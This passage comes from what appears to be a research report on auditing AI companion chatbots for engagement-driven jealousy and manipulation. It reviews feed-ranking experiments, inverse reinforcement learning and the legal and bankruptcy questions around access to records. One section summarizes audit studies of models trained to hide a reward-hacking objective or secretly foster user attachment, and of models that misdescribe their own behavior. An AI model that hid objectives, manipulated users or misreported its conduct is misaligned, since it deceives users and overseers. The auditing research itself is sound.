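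Replies may explain part of this. People sometimes reply to a post to confront its author, and X is known to have weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when users argue with posts they dislike, they lead the ranking algorithm to show them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. In a companion app, by contrast, almost everything the user does is a reply. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have no separate signal, such as likes, to offset the angry messages.

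### Separating the recommender from the viewer

An ordinary sock-puppet audit can show what a system offers to different kinds of people. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 such experiments and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. After each account watched Democratic or Republican content, the two groups' recommendations differed in systematic and unequal ways. The audit can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

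Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by starting from the viewing histories of real people. For each person they ran four accounts:

1. All four watched the same 60 videos from the person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually chosen.
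3. The other three ignored the person's choices. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked at random from that sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

If y(person) is the average partisanship of the videos the first account watched, and y(rule) is the average for an account that only followed recommendations, the researchers define the person's own preference as

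preference = y(person) − y(rule)

A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. Across 125 histories, deliberately weighted toward viewers of far-right channels, the difference was positive under all three rules. It was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. On average, then, YouTube's recommendations made people's viewing less partisan.

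This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was drawing people toward the extremes, at least after it changed its recommendations in 2019. It is weaker evidence about anger because Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored videos by their channel's partisanship, so an angry video from a centrist channel would count as moderate. The real histories may also include videos people found through earlier recommendations. If so, some of the measured "preference" is an earlier effect of the recommender.

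A second experiment measured how long an account's old viewing history affected YouTube's recommendations. After an account with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos almost disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage. An auditor could adapt this test to a companion bot by provoking a quarrel, switching to calm conversation and counting the messages until the bot's accusations stop. If they stop at once, the user was probably prompting them. If they continue, the cause could be a jealous persona, a stored memory or the bot's training.

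### What happens when researchers reorder the feed

Other researchers have changed the feed themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension either moved these posts down or added more of them. Seeing fewer of these posts lowered people's anger while using the feed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more raised it by about 5 points. Neither difference was detectable in a survey after the experiment.

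The engagement results are harder to reconcile with the theory that anger increases engagement. Neither change measurably affected time spent, posting, replies or likes. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

Hostility could still spread in a feed whose ranking didn't reward it, because some political posts are hostile. In the participants' original feeds, 32% of posts were political and a third of those were hostile, so hostile political posts made up about 10.6% of the total. If ranking by engagement raised the political share to 48%, the hostile share would rise to about 16%. Jealousy could spread the same way in a companion bot if its company rewarded romantic replies and some of them were jealous.

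Other evidence points toward a direct effect. The political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological one, so the feeds differed in more than the amount of politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also cites a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues that found a causal link between toxic content and engagement. These studies measured anger, toxicity and partisan hostility, which overlap but are not the same. A post about a train delay, for example, can be angry without being hostile to a political party.

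Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest of the reranking experiments. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension. Some kept the normal ranking and the others got one of five alternatives, such as a feed that promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

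When the extension replaced each platform's ranking, time use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already maximized the time these people spent, replacing it could not have increased that time. X may have been optimizing for something else, optimizing for time poorly, or doing so more successfully on phones, where the extension couldn't change the feed. An auditor therefore can't conclude that jealousy increases engagement just because a company that measures engagement runs a jealous bot.

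In several large experiments conducted with Meta, researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected political attitudes, including polarization. In 2026 Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching X users between the ranked and chronological feeds had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but did not change hostility between parties. These experiments measured how feeds affect their readers. A ranking can show people angrier posts without changing their politics. Similarly, optimizing a companion bot for an engagement metric could make it act jealous without measurably harming its users.

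An auditor also needs to know whether an experiment changed how much people used the product. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a change to the feed made users share fewer toxic posts, but mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. A company that removed a retention feature from its companion app might report fewer accusations only because people were chatting less. The auditor would need the number of accusations per thousand replies as well as the total.

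### Which methods work for a bot

The feed studies could attribute effects to ranking because the posts existed before they were ranked. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, X's users write about 400 million posts a day and each reads only a few hundred. With the ranking turned off, the same posts are still available for comparison. A companion bot generates each reply during the conversation, and any training that made the bot act jealous also shaped the reply's wording. No version of the reply exists without that training's influence, so the auditor has to construct a baseline.

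Best-of-N is an exception because it generates several drafts and shows the user only the top-ranked one, like a feed that shows only its top post. If the company logs the rejected drafts, an auditor can compare them with the chosen one, much as Milli and colleagues compared two sets of tweets.

| Method | What it shows about a feed | Use with a companion bot |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ranked and unranked items | What the ranking promotes | Works for logged drafts and lists of characters, but not for changes to the model's weights |
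| Ask users what they want | Where engagement and stated wishes differ | Works, though someone may enjoy a jealous scene as fiction |
| Run sock puppets with different profiles | How treatment varies between users | Works, but measures behavior and not its cause |
| Replay a real user's history | How far the user's choices explain the result | Works only until the bot's replies diverge from the original chat |
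| Reorder items in the browser | How the content affects users | An extension could hide a jealous reply, but the bot would still have it in memory |

Replaying a history is the hardest method to transfer to companion bots. A YouTube video is the same whatever the account watched before it, but a user's chat message answers the bot's previous one, so if the bot writes something new, the old answer may make no sense. An auditor can reduce this problem by loading the same past conversation into several accounts, if the app allows it, and then sending each a different next message. Comparing the replies shows how much the latest message matters, but not why the bot responds as it does.

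### When the app ranks characters

The feed methods apply almost directly to one part of a companion app, its lists of user-made characters, because these characters, like posts, exist before the app ranks them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how Character.AI users find characters through categories such as "Featured" and a search page that highlights trending ones. Possessive characters are available. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined the opening messages of 2.1 million characters and found stories that ranged from toxic relationships to arranged marriages. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether the app shows possessive characters more often than comparable calm ones.

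Even a modest advantage could matter if the app ranks characters by use. Suppose that each week an app gives every type of character exposure in proportion to the messages it received the week before, and that possessive characters draw w times as many messages per viewer as the rest. The odds that a user is shown a possessive one then follow

odds after t weeks = starting odds × wᵗ

If possessive characters start with 2% of the exposure and w is 1.2, they will have about 11% after ten weeks and 44% after twenty, even though the language model doesn't change. Real growth would probably slow down as the people who like such characters found them, but it isn't limited to a factor of four, as it is with best-of-4.

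Creators can speed this up by writing what the ranking rewards. After Facebook overhauled its ranking in 2018, one Polish political party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and it blamed the change. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested the effect of ranking itself in an experiment, though with political content. It found that combining personalized lists with a reward for engagement made people's choices more extreme.

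To test a companion app, an auditor could record the promoted characters each day and compare them with randomly chosen characters of the same age and genre. Raters who didn't know which characters were promoted would score the descriptions for possessiveness. Because users may look for possessive characters on their own, the auditor could also run one account that always opens the top suggestion and another that repeats a real user's choices, as in the YouTube study. To check whether the model had changed too, the auditor would send the same plain character the same messages every week. If its replies stayed calm while the promoted characters became more possessive, the list of promoted characters would be the likely cause.

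### Can a system learn to change its users?

A system can improve its score by changing its users as well as by learning to serve their existing tastes. For example, a recommender that has to predict clicks can learn people's interests or make those interests easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if pursuing it would improve the score but the learning method doesn't lead the system to pursue it. They built two small tests to find out when a system does pursue such an incentive.

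In one test, the learner plays a repeated game against its own past self. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point in the next round:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers set the learner to count only the current round, in which defecting is always better. A learner that cooperates anyway is responding to the incentive to change its own future circumstances. The other test is a prediction task in which a deliberately bad guess about one number makes another number easier to predict next time.

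Standard learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though they were trained on the same score as before.

A company that runs several versions of a bot and keeps the winner is doing something similar. Suppose a bot's jealousy annoys users today but leads them to see less of their friends, so they chat more next month. A bot trained only on today's messages should avoid jealousy. But if the company compares versions after a month and copies the best one, it may keep a jealous version even if no one intended to isolate users.

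Measuring for only one day might not prevent this. Some learners in the game failed even when the selection step used only a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Similarly, if users have spent weeks with one version of a companion, one day's message count partly reflects how that version had already affected them.

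The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions could change readers' interests and drive some readers away. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers designed the simulation to allow these changes, so the result shows that the training method matters, but it doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way. Williams and colleagues' booking bot is a more direct example because it learned to talk users out of wanting a ticket.

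Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it has made. A companion company could do this by moving users between versions every day. Context swapping greatly reduced the problem in both small tests but did not work well in the news simulation, so a company couldn't rely on it. Moving users could still help an auditor, who could randomly move some people to a second version after a month with the first. If they kept sending more messages than people who had used the second version all along, the first version would have changed its users rather than just suited them better.

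## Inferring the objective from transcripts, model access and company records

Only the company can move users between versions of its bot. Auditors without its cooperation may have only a collection of chats. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations of AI systems by what the investigator can access. With black-box access, an investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access covers the product around the model, such as system prompts and logs. White-box access covers the model's weights, training data and training settings.

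*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses similar terms but puts training data, logs and internal documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The separation is useful for companion bots because even a complete copy of the model may not show an auditor which metric shaped it. If a company rewarded long chats, the weights changed, but they contain no record of the reward. According to the paper, outside evaluators rarely if ever get training data or even basic documentation of how a developer trained a model.

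### Estimating a reward from chats

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behavior that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, applied this method to about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. (Chu also led the earlier study of companion-chat screenshots.)

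The researchers sorted each user message into one of five states: distress with an outside trigger, distress without one, a request for help, a statement of belief, or no vulnerability. They sorted each bot reply into one of seven types: pushback or referral, caring, advice, a follow-up question, validation of feelings, agreement with a belief, or other. A language model did most of the labeling. It agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, though it missed about two-thirds of the pushback and referrals.

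The method assumes that the bot chooses replies according to three equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here r(s,a) is the reward for giving reply type a to a user in state s. P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the user's next message will be in state s′, which the researchers estimated from the chats. The discount factor γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the user's next state. V is the value of having a user in state s. It combines the Q values of all the reply types and is close to the largest one, or somewhat higher if several replies are nearly as good. The last line gives the probability of each reply type, which rises with its Q and is never zero.

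To fit the model, the researchers guess a reward, solve the equations, and compare the predicted replies with the real ones. If the bot gave advice more often than predicted, they raise the reward for advice and solve again, until the two match. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this finds the reward under which the observed replies are most likely.

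When users expressed distress without an outside trigger, GPT-4.1 gave advice 25 percentage points more often than Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika. Replika tended to ask follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, probably because its chats involved 112 different characters. These differences could partly come from how the researchers got the data, since users donated the Character.AI and Replika chats, while the GPT-4.1 chats came from an experiment with 110 participants.

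GPT-4.1's behavior changed over the four weeks of that experiment. Its probability of asking a distressed user a follow-up question fell by 6.5 percentage points a week if the distress had an outside trigger and by 8.3 if it didn't. In the second case, it also set more boundaries and referred users elsewhere more often. The mix of user messages stayed about the same. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone retrained the model on these users, so a bot's manner can apparently change during a relationship without new selection. The bot's memory of earlier sessions may be part of the reason.

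We would expect a bot selected to draw replies to ask questions, as Replika does, because BlenderBot asked for information more often when it was selected for getting any reply. But we would expect the same if the company had instructed its bot to be a curious listener. Inverse reinforcement learning would assign the same high reward to questions in both cases.

### Why different rewards can produce the same bot

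Chu and colleagues write that their method can't recover a platform's training objective from transcripts, and that it supports claims about how systems respond, "not why". They estimate an "effective reward", which explains the behavior of the whole product, including the underlying model, the system prompt and any safety layers. If they applied the method to Ani's chats and counted jealousy as a type of reply, they would probably find a substantial reward for jealousy, because xAI told Ani to be jealous.

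There is also a mathematical problem, which would remain even if training were the only influence on the bot. Suppose a bot accuses the user in 20% of its replies and soothes the user in the other 80%, whether the user is calm or upset. An accusation leaves the user upset 90% of the time, and a soothing reply does so 10% of the time. With γ at 0.95, both of these rewards produce exactly that behavior:

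| User's state and bot's reply | Probability of the reply | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, accuse | 20% | −1.61 | 0.96 |
| Calm, soothe | 80% | −0.22 | 0.06 |
| Upset, accuse | 20% | −1.61 | −2.04 |
| Upset, soothe | 80% | −0.22 | −2.94 |

Reward A scores an accusation lower than a soothing reply, so the bot usually soothes. Reward B scores an accusation about 0.9 higher, but it also penalizes every turn with an upset user, so the bot still usually soothes to avoid upsetting the user. An auditor who saw only the chats couldn't tell whether the company had penalized accusations or rewarded them.

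Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that such alternatives always exist. Choose any value v(s) for each state, and the reward

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

will produce the policy π. Reward A in the table sets v to 0 for both states, and reward B sets it to −3 for an upset user. With five states and seven reply types, there are 35 rewards to find. The chats supply only 30 independent probabilities, because the seven in each state have to add up to 1, so five numbers remain free.

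More data wouldn't fix this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reasonably argues that an auditor with more data and computing power may be able to do an important audit even if the company resists giving access to the model. But here, a million more chats would make the 30 probabilities more precise and still leave the same five numbers undetermined. A finer scale wouldn't help either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for states and actions that vary continuously, as warmth scores do.

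Cao and colleagues showed that, in theory, an auditor can recover the reward up to a constant by observing the best policy for that reward in two sufficiently different environments. The proof would require the bot to behave optimally in both, so comparing two groups of users who react differently to accusations would not be enough if the company trained the bot only once, because it would bring the same habits to both groups.

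### What the method would miss about jealousy

The study wasn't designed to detect jealousy, and none of the seven reply types covers it. If a bot asked, "Why do you have another man?", the labeler might have classified it as a follow-up question or as "other". The researchers later examined the "other" replies and divided them mainly into role-play, small talk and practical tasks, but they didn't count jealous ones.

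They also removed chats in which the user was narrating a story or playing a fictional character. This and a filter for very short chats reduced the donated transcripts from 553 to 145. Removing the fictional chats made sense for a study of how bots respond to sincere distress, but it may have removed many of the scenes in which companions become jealous. For example, the Maoxiang user whose bot accused her of being unfaithful was role-playing a lecture at the time.

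A revised version could keep those chats and add a reply type for jealousy, but it still wouldn't capture volatility well. The equations use only the user's latest message, not the bot's previous reply. A bot that was warm for ten turns and then hostile for ten could therefore get the same estimated policy as one that switched every turn. Chu and colleagues found that a model using the bot's previous reply as well made better predictions for all three services, so the missing information matters even for ordinary replies.

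### Searching a model for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known test of what an auditor can learn from deeper access. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models by giving answers it predicted they would score highly, even if users would not want those answers. They also trained it to keep this objective secret. Then they asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

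Three teams could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. A fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. This suggests that access matters a lot, but with only one team restricted in this way, we can't rule out that it was less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws, so a team could find the answer by searching for text. A companion company's training data is more likely to consist of chats and scores, with no document explaining that jealousy increases engagement.

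Later that year, researchers had AI agents repeat the exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. One agent noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often and followed that clue. Tools for interpreting the model's internal computations and for searching its training data were key to success. The developers had used this exercise to improve the agents, so the results may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

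*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger set of models and found less benefit from looking inside them. The study trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and had an AI agent investigate each version using different tools. The agent identified the behavior 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58% without access to the weights. Tools that examined the model's internals helped the agent with some versions but hindered it with others. None of the tools searched the training data, which may be why the results differ from those of the earlier exercise.

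One of the 14 behaviors, "Emotional Bond," is relevant to companion bots. Models with this behavior secretly try to make users attached to them and steer conversations toward emotional connection. The agent reliably identified the behavior by chatting with the models, because it showed up in ordinary replies even though the models rarely admitted it. Jealousy may be harder to find if it appears only when the user mentions a rival, but an auditor who suspects it can mention one.

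In AuditBench, an agent succeeds if it names a model's behavior, even if it can't tell what caused it. Sheshadri and colleagues produced each behavior in two ways, by training on example chats and by training on documents that described the behavior. They have released the models, so someone could now test whether an auditor can tell the two kinds of training apart. A more useful test for companion bots would also include models that acquired the behavior from an engagement reward, which AuditBench doesn't have.

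The same limit applies to Marks and colleagues' exercise, in which the teams looked for an objective the model was pursuing. If a companion bot's jealousy is only a habit, the auditor has no hidden goal to find.

### Is the bot's own explanation evidence?

An auditor could also ask the bot why it acted jealous. If it replies that its makers trained it to keep users talking, that is evidence only if a bot trained this way is more likely to say so than one that wasn't. A bot playing a jealous character might say it for dramatic effect, and any recent model was probably trained on articles that accuse companion apps of training bots this way.

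A bot can accurately report text in its prompt. Sydney, for example, could reveal its secret rules because they were in its prompt. Companies don't normally put the reward function or A/B test results there, so a bot asked about its training can't report them in the same way.

Models are poor at describing even their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with the models' actual behavior. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 means the predictions ranked the situations perfectly and 0 means there was no relationship. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28, so the models apparently drew on general knowledge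 about chatbots rather than knowledge of themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Training can even make a model worse at describing its own behavior. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to avoid certain ingredients when writing recipes. After training, the model followed the rule 90% of the time, up from 4%, but its average score for stating the rule when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A companion bot might similarly learn to sulk whenever a user mentions a friend, yet deny it.

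Pressing for a confession has the opposite risk. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' internal activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to misbehavior they didn't have. This sent the agent after false leads, and its success rate dropped from 35.5% to 22.3%. An auditor who got a companion bot to "admit" that it manipulates users for profit could be misled in the same way.

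A more promising approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a method that produced useful reports in every setting tested, including some where an earlier method had failed completely. But the method needs the original training data or something very similar, and it was tested only on models trained with examples, not rewards. It also reveals what the model learned to do, so the auditor would still need to find out which metric, if any, led the model to learn it.

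The most direct check on a companion's self-description comes from Lita, a bot that Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026, *Where the Evidence Lives*) ran for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. Lita said it was changing and growing through its conversations, but the logs and source code showed that the mechanism meant to build up this change had never worked. It compared memories by splitting sentences at the spaces, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. A second memory layer, meant to learn each user's habits, had the same fault and had discarded 73.6% of its observations.

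Only one of the nine users agreed that Lita was changing through conversation. But on average they gave it a middling rating for understanding their interests, even though the memory layer responsible for this wasn't accumulating anything. The sample is tiny, and the study is about memory, not jealousy. Still, it shows that a companion can fluently describe a process that never happened, and that an auditor with the logs and source code can detect this.

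### What company records could prove

Records from a companion company could answer questions that neither the chats nor the weights can. Each kind of record would answer a different part of the question:

| Record | What it could establish | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's definition and the scores it gave | Whether jealous replies scored higher than calm ones | Whether those scores changed the bot |
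| Saved versions of the model from during training | When jealousy became more common | Which of the changes made at that point was responsible |
| A/B results, with chats from each version | Whether a more jealous version won, and on which metric | Whether it won because of the jealousy |
| Drafts of the system prompt and persona | Whether someone asked for jealousy | Why they asked |
| Internal messages | What staff wanted and knew | How much more common the behavior became |

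The records are most persuasive together. If the reward model scored jealous replies higher than similar calm ones, and accusations became three times as common while the company trained on those scores, the metric would be the most likely cause of the increase.

Internal messages are weaker evidence of cause than the other records. Optimization could make a bot act jealous even if nobody at the company wrote about jealousy, and a team might never act on a manager's message that jealousy would be good for retention. Messages are better evidence of what the company did once it knew about a problem. OpenAI released its flattering update despite testers' doubts, and Facebook kept rewarding angry reactions after its own data scientists had linked them to misinformation. In both cases, the company's knowledge matters for assigning blame, but the evidence of cause comes from the rewards and the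 tests.

Auditors also need records of the options the company rejected, such as unsent drafts and the prompts and chats of losing versions. Companies have little commercial reason to store any of this for years.

### Do the laws require proof of cause, and do they open records?

Outsiders often need legal powers to get such records. The main laws and inquiries that apply to companion bots differ in what someone has to prove and in who gets to see the evidence:

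| Law or inquiry | Proof of cause or intent? | Access to records? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders of September 2025 | None needed | Yes, for the FTC |
| California's SB 243 | Not of why the bot misbehaved | Yearly safety reports only |
| New York's companion law | No | No routine access |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Harmful effect can be enough | Yes, for regulators |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not for a data request | Yes, for approved researchers, but only from very large platforms |

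The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Among other things, it asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children. These questions bear more directly on the cause of a bot's behavior than anything in the state laws. But the answers go to the FTC, which can't publish trade secrets, so other auditors may never see the details. If the FTC later sued a company for an unfair practice, it would not have to prove intent, but it would have to prove substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh.

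California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. People can sue if they show that a violation injured them, and they don't have to show that a metric shaped the bot. From July 2027, companies must report each year on crisis referrals and their suicide procedures. An early draft also required regular outside audits and reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed those provisions. If they had kept them, auditors might now be examining records that would show whether a metric had made a bot's affection intermittent.

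New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicide and on reminding users that the bot isn't human. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A bot that acts jealous could comply with both state laws if it gave the required notices and handled talk of suicide properly. The attorney general can demand documents in an investigation, but these may not include training records if the investigation is about whether the app displayed a notice.

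The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing manipulation itself. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines say the ban can also cover techniques a system learned from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. That could include manipulation that arose as a side effect of optimization. A regulator would still have to show the effect and the harm, and making someone send five more messages after a goodbye may not count as significant harm.

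National regulators can demand documents to enforce the ban. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 over companies that make general-purpose models, including the power to request documents and evaluate a model. This could help show what a companion bot inherited from its underlying model, but regulators would have to obtain records of the companion company's own A/B tests separately.

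The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws that gives independent researchers a way to get internal data. This access covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than Character.AI had. Meta's AI characters may be easier to study this way because Instagram is large enough. Researchers would still have to show that their request concerns a systemic risk, such as harm to users' mental health.

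Most of these rules don't require proof of cause, which makes them easier to enforce. A regulator doesn't have to reconstruct a training run to show that a bot failed to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. But the rules also give companies little reason to keep evidence of why a bot became jealous. Lawsuits can bring out such evidence because each side can demand documents from the other. Character.AI settled several suits over harm to teenagers earlier in 2026, which made those cases less likely to reveal how the company had trained its bots.

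### When the company is for sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the evidence can also pass to a new owner. The company held an auction at the start of December and announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was the winning bidder for the app, the brand, the AI models and certain other assets, for more than $32 million. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

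Smirks and Pangs had existed for less than three weeks when it won. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required the company to disclose it. An auditor who had spent months negotiating access with Character.AI's managers might soon have to start again with people who had no part in building the bot.

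The buyer will also receive user information, so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of this data. They estimated that it covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré. The company has since said that it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data.

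Protecting users' privacy may make a later audit harder. There are good reasons to restrict or delete the chats, because they contain people's most personal disclosures. But they are the best record of what the bots said, and of whether jealousy became more common after a change to the model. If someone deletes the minors' chats because no buyer is allowed to have them, an auditor can no longer check how the bots treated those users. A court could reduce this conflict by having an independent custodian keep a sealed copy for approved investigations.

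The fate of the other records is less clear. The company's announcement mentions the models and user information, but not old model versions, reward models, A/B results or internal messages. These may be among the "certain other Company assets", or they may stay with the company as it winds down. A draft contract for buyers from early November left the list of assets blank, sold everything "as is", and included none of the nine conditions that the states had set for handling user data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The final contract or the court's order could still add such terms.

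Some evidence should survive in any case, because Character Technologies received one of the FTC's orders and the government also has whatever the company submitted. Those answers may describe how the company measured engagement, but they are unlikely to include every model and experiment. To learn why a Character.AI companion once asked a young woman about "another man", an auditor would need the model and character instructions in use that day, and the tests that led the company to choose that model. The buyer might receive all of these and not know which files matter.

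## Tests that separate optimization from other causes

Whoever obtains Character.AI's files will have to decide which comparisons to make, and so will an outsider with only an account on the app. The earlier cases offer some guidance, because people established the cause in some but not others.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Behavior | Known or likely source | Main evidence | Access behind the evidence |
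|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companions on BIMOBIMO, Maoxiang and Character.AI | Blocking, accusations, a suicide threat | Unknown, though a user-written persona probably explains the threat | Users' memories and screenshots | Interviews with users |
| Goodbyes on six companion apps | Pleading, guilt, refusing to let the user go | Unknown | 200 scripted goodbyes per app | Ordinary accounts and two APIs |
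| Chai | Longer chats and better retention, with no report on tone | Selection explains the engagement | The same bot with and without a reward model | The company's own systems |
| BlenderBot | More controversial when selected for any reply than for joyful replies | Selection | One bot with several classifiers | The model and its user logs |
| Ani | Jealousy with swearing | Instruction | A leaked prompt that source code confirmed | Code from Grok's website |
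| Sydney | Declarations of love, hostility | No known instruction; probably long chats and characters learned from fiction | Microsoft's explanation and the bot's rules | The system prompt, but no training records |
| GPT-4o | Flattery | Selection on approval, combined with other changes | OpenAI's account of its training | Training and test records |
| Simulated therapy users | Encouraging harmful habits in 2% of users | Selection | The same model before and after training | Full control of the training |
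| Facebook and Twitter feeds | More angry posts | Selection | Ranking formulas, and a feed with the ranking off | Leaked documents or a browser extension |

A document settled the question for Ani, and a comparison with the same system without the training or ranking settled it for the simulated users and Twitter's feed. Reading more chats didn't settle any of these cases. Most of the companion bots that users found jealous are in the first row, where nobody had a document or a comparison.

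### What each source predicts

Six tests could supply the missing comparisons. The table shows the result an auditor should expect from each test if the volatility had a single source.

| Test | Selection on engagement | Instruction | Training text | User's steering | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Peaks where volatility raises the metric | Peaks where the prompt asks for it | Peaks where stories have drama | Follows the user's tone | No link to commercial moments |
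| Baseline with the same persona | App exceeds baseline | No gap if both have the same prompt | No gap if both use the same model | No gap if both get the same messages | Gap if the fault is in the app |
| Change across versions | Moves with the metric | Moves with the prompt | Moves with the underlying model | Steady if the script is steady | Moves with software updates |
| Concentration | Highest in users who respond by chatting more | Even, unless the prompt singles people out | Even across similar chats | Highest in users who start quarrels | Highest where the fault occurs, such as long chats |
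| Matched pairs | Volatile version usually scores higher | No particular preference | No particular preference | No particular preference | No particular preference |
| Removing the engagement signal | Volatility falls | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Real bots often have several sources at once, so an auditor should expect a mixture of these patterns.

### Timing at commercially important moments

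A companion bot would be likely to get upset when the user leaves whether it was selected for longer chats, instructed to keep users talking, or trained on fiction. Characters in novels get upset at goodbyes and at news of a rival, so a reaction at either of these obvious test points doesn't by itself show that optimization caused it.

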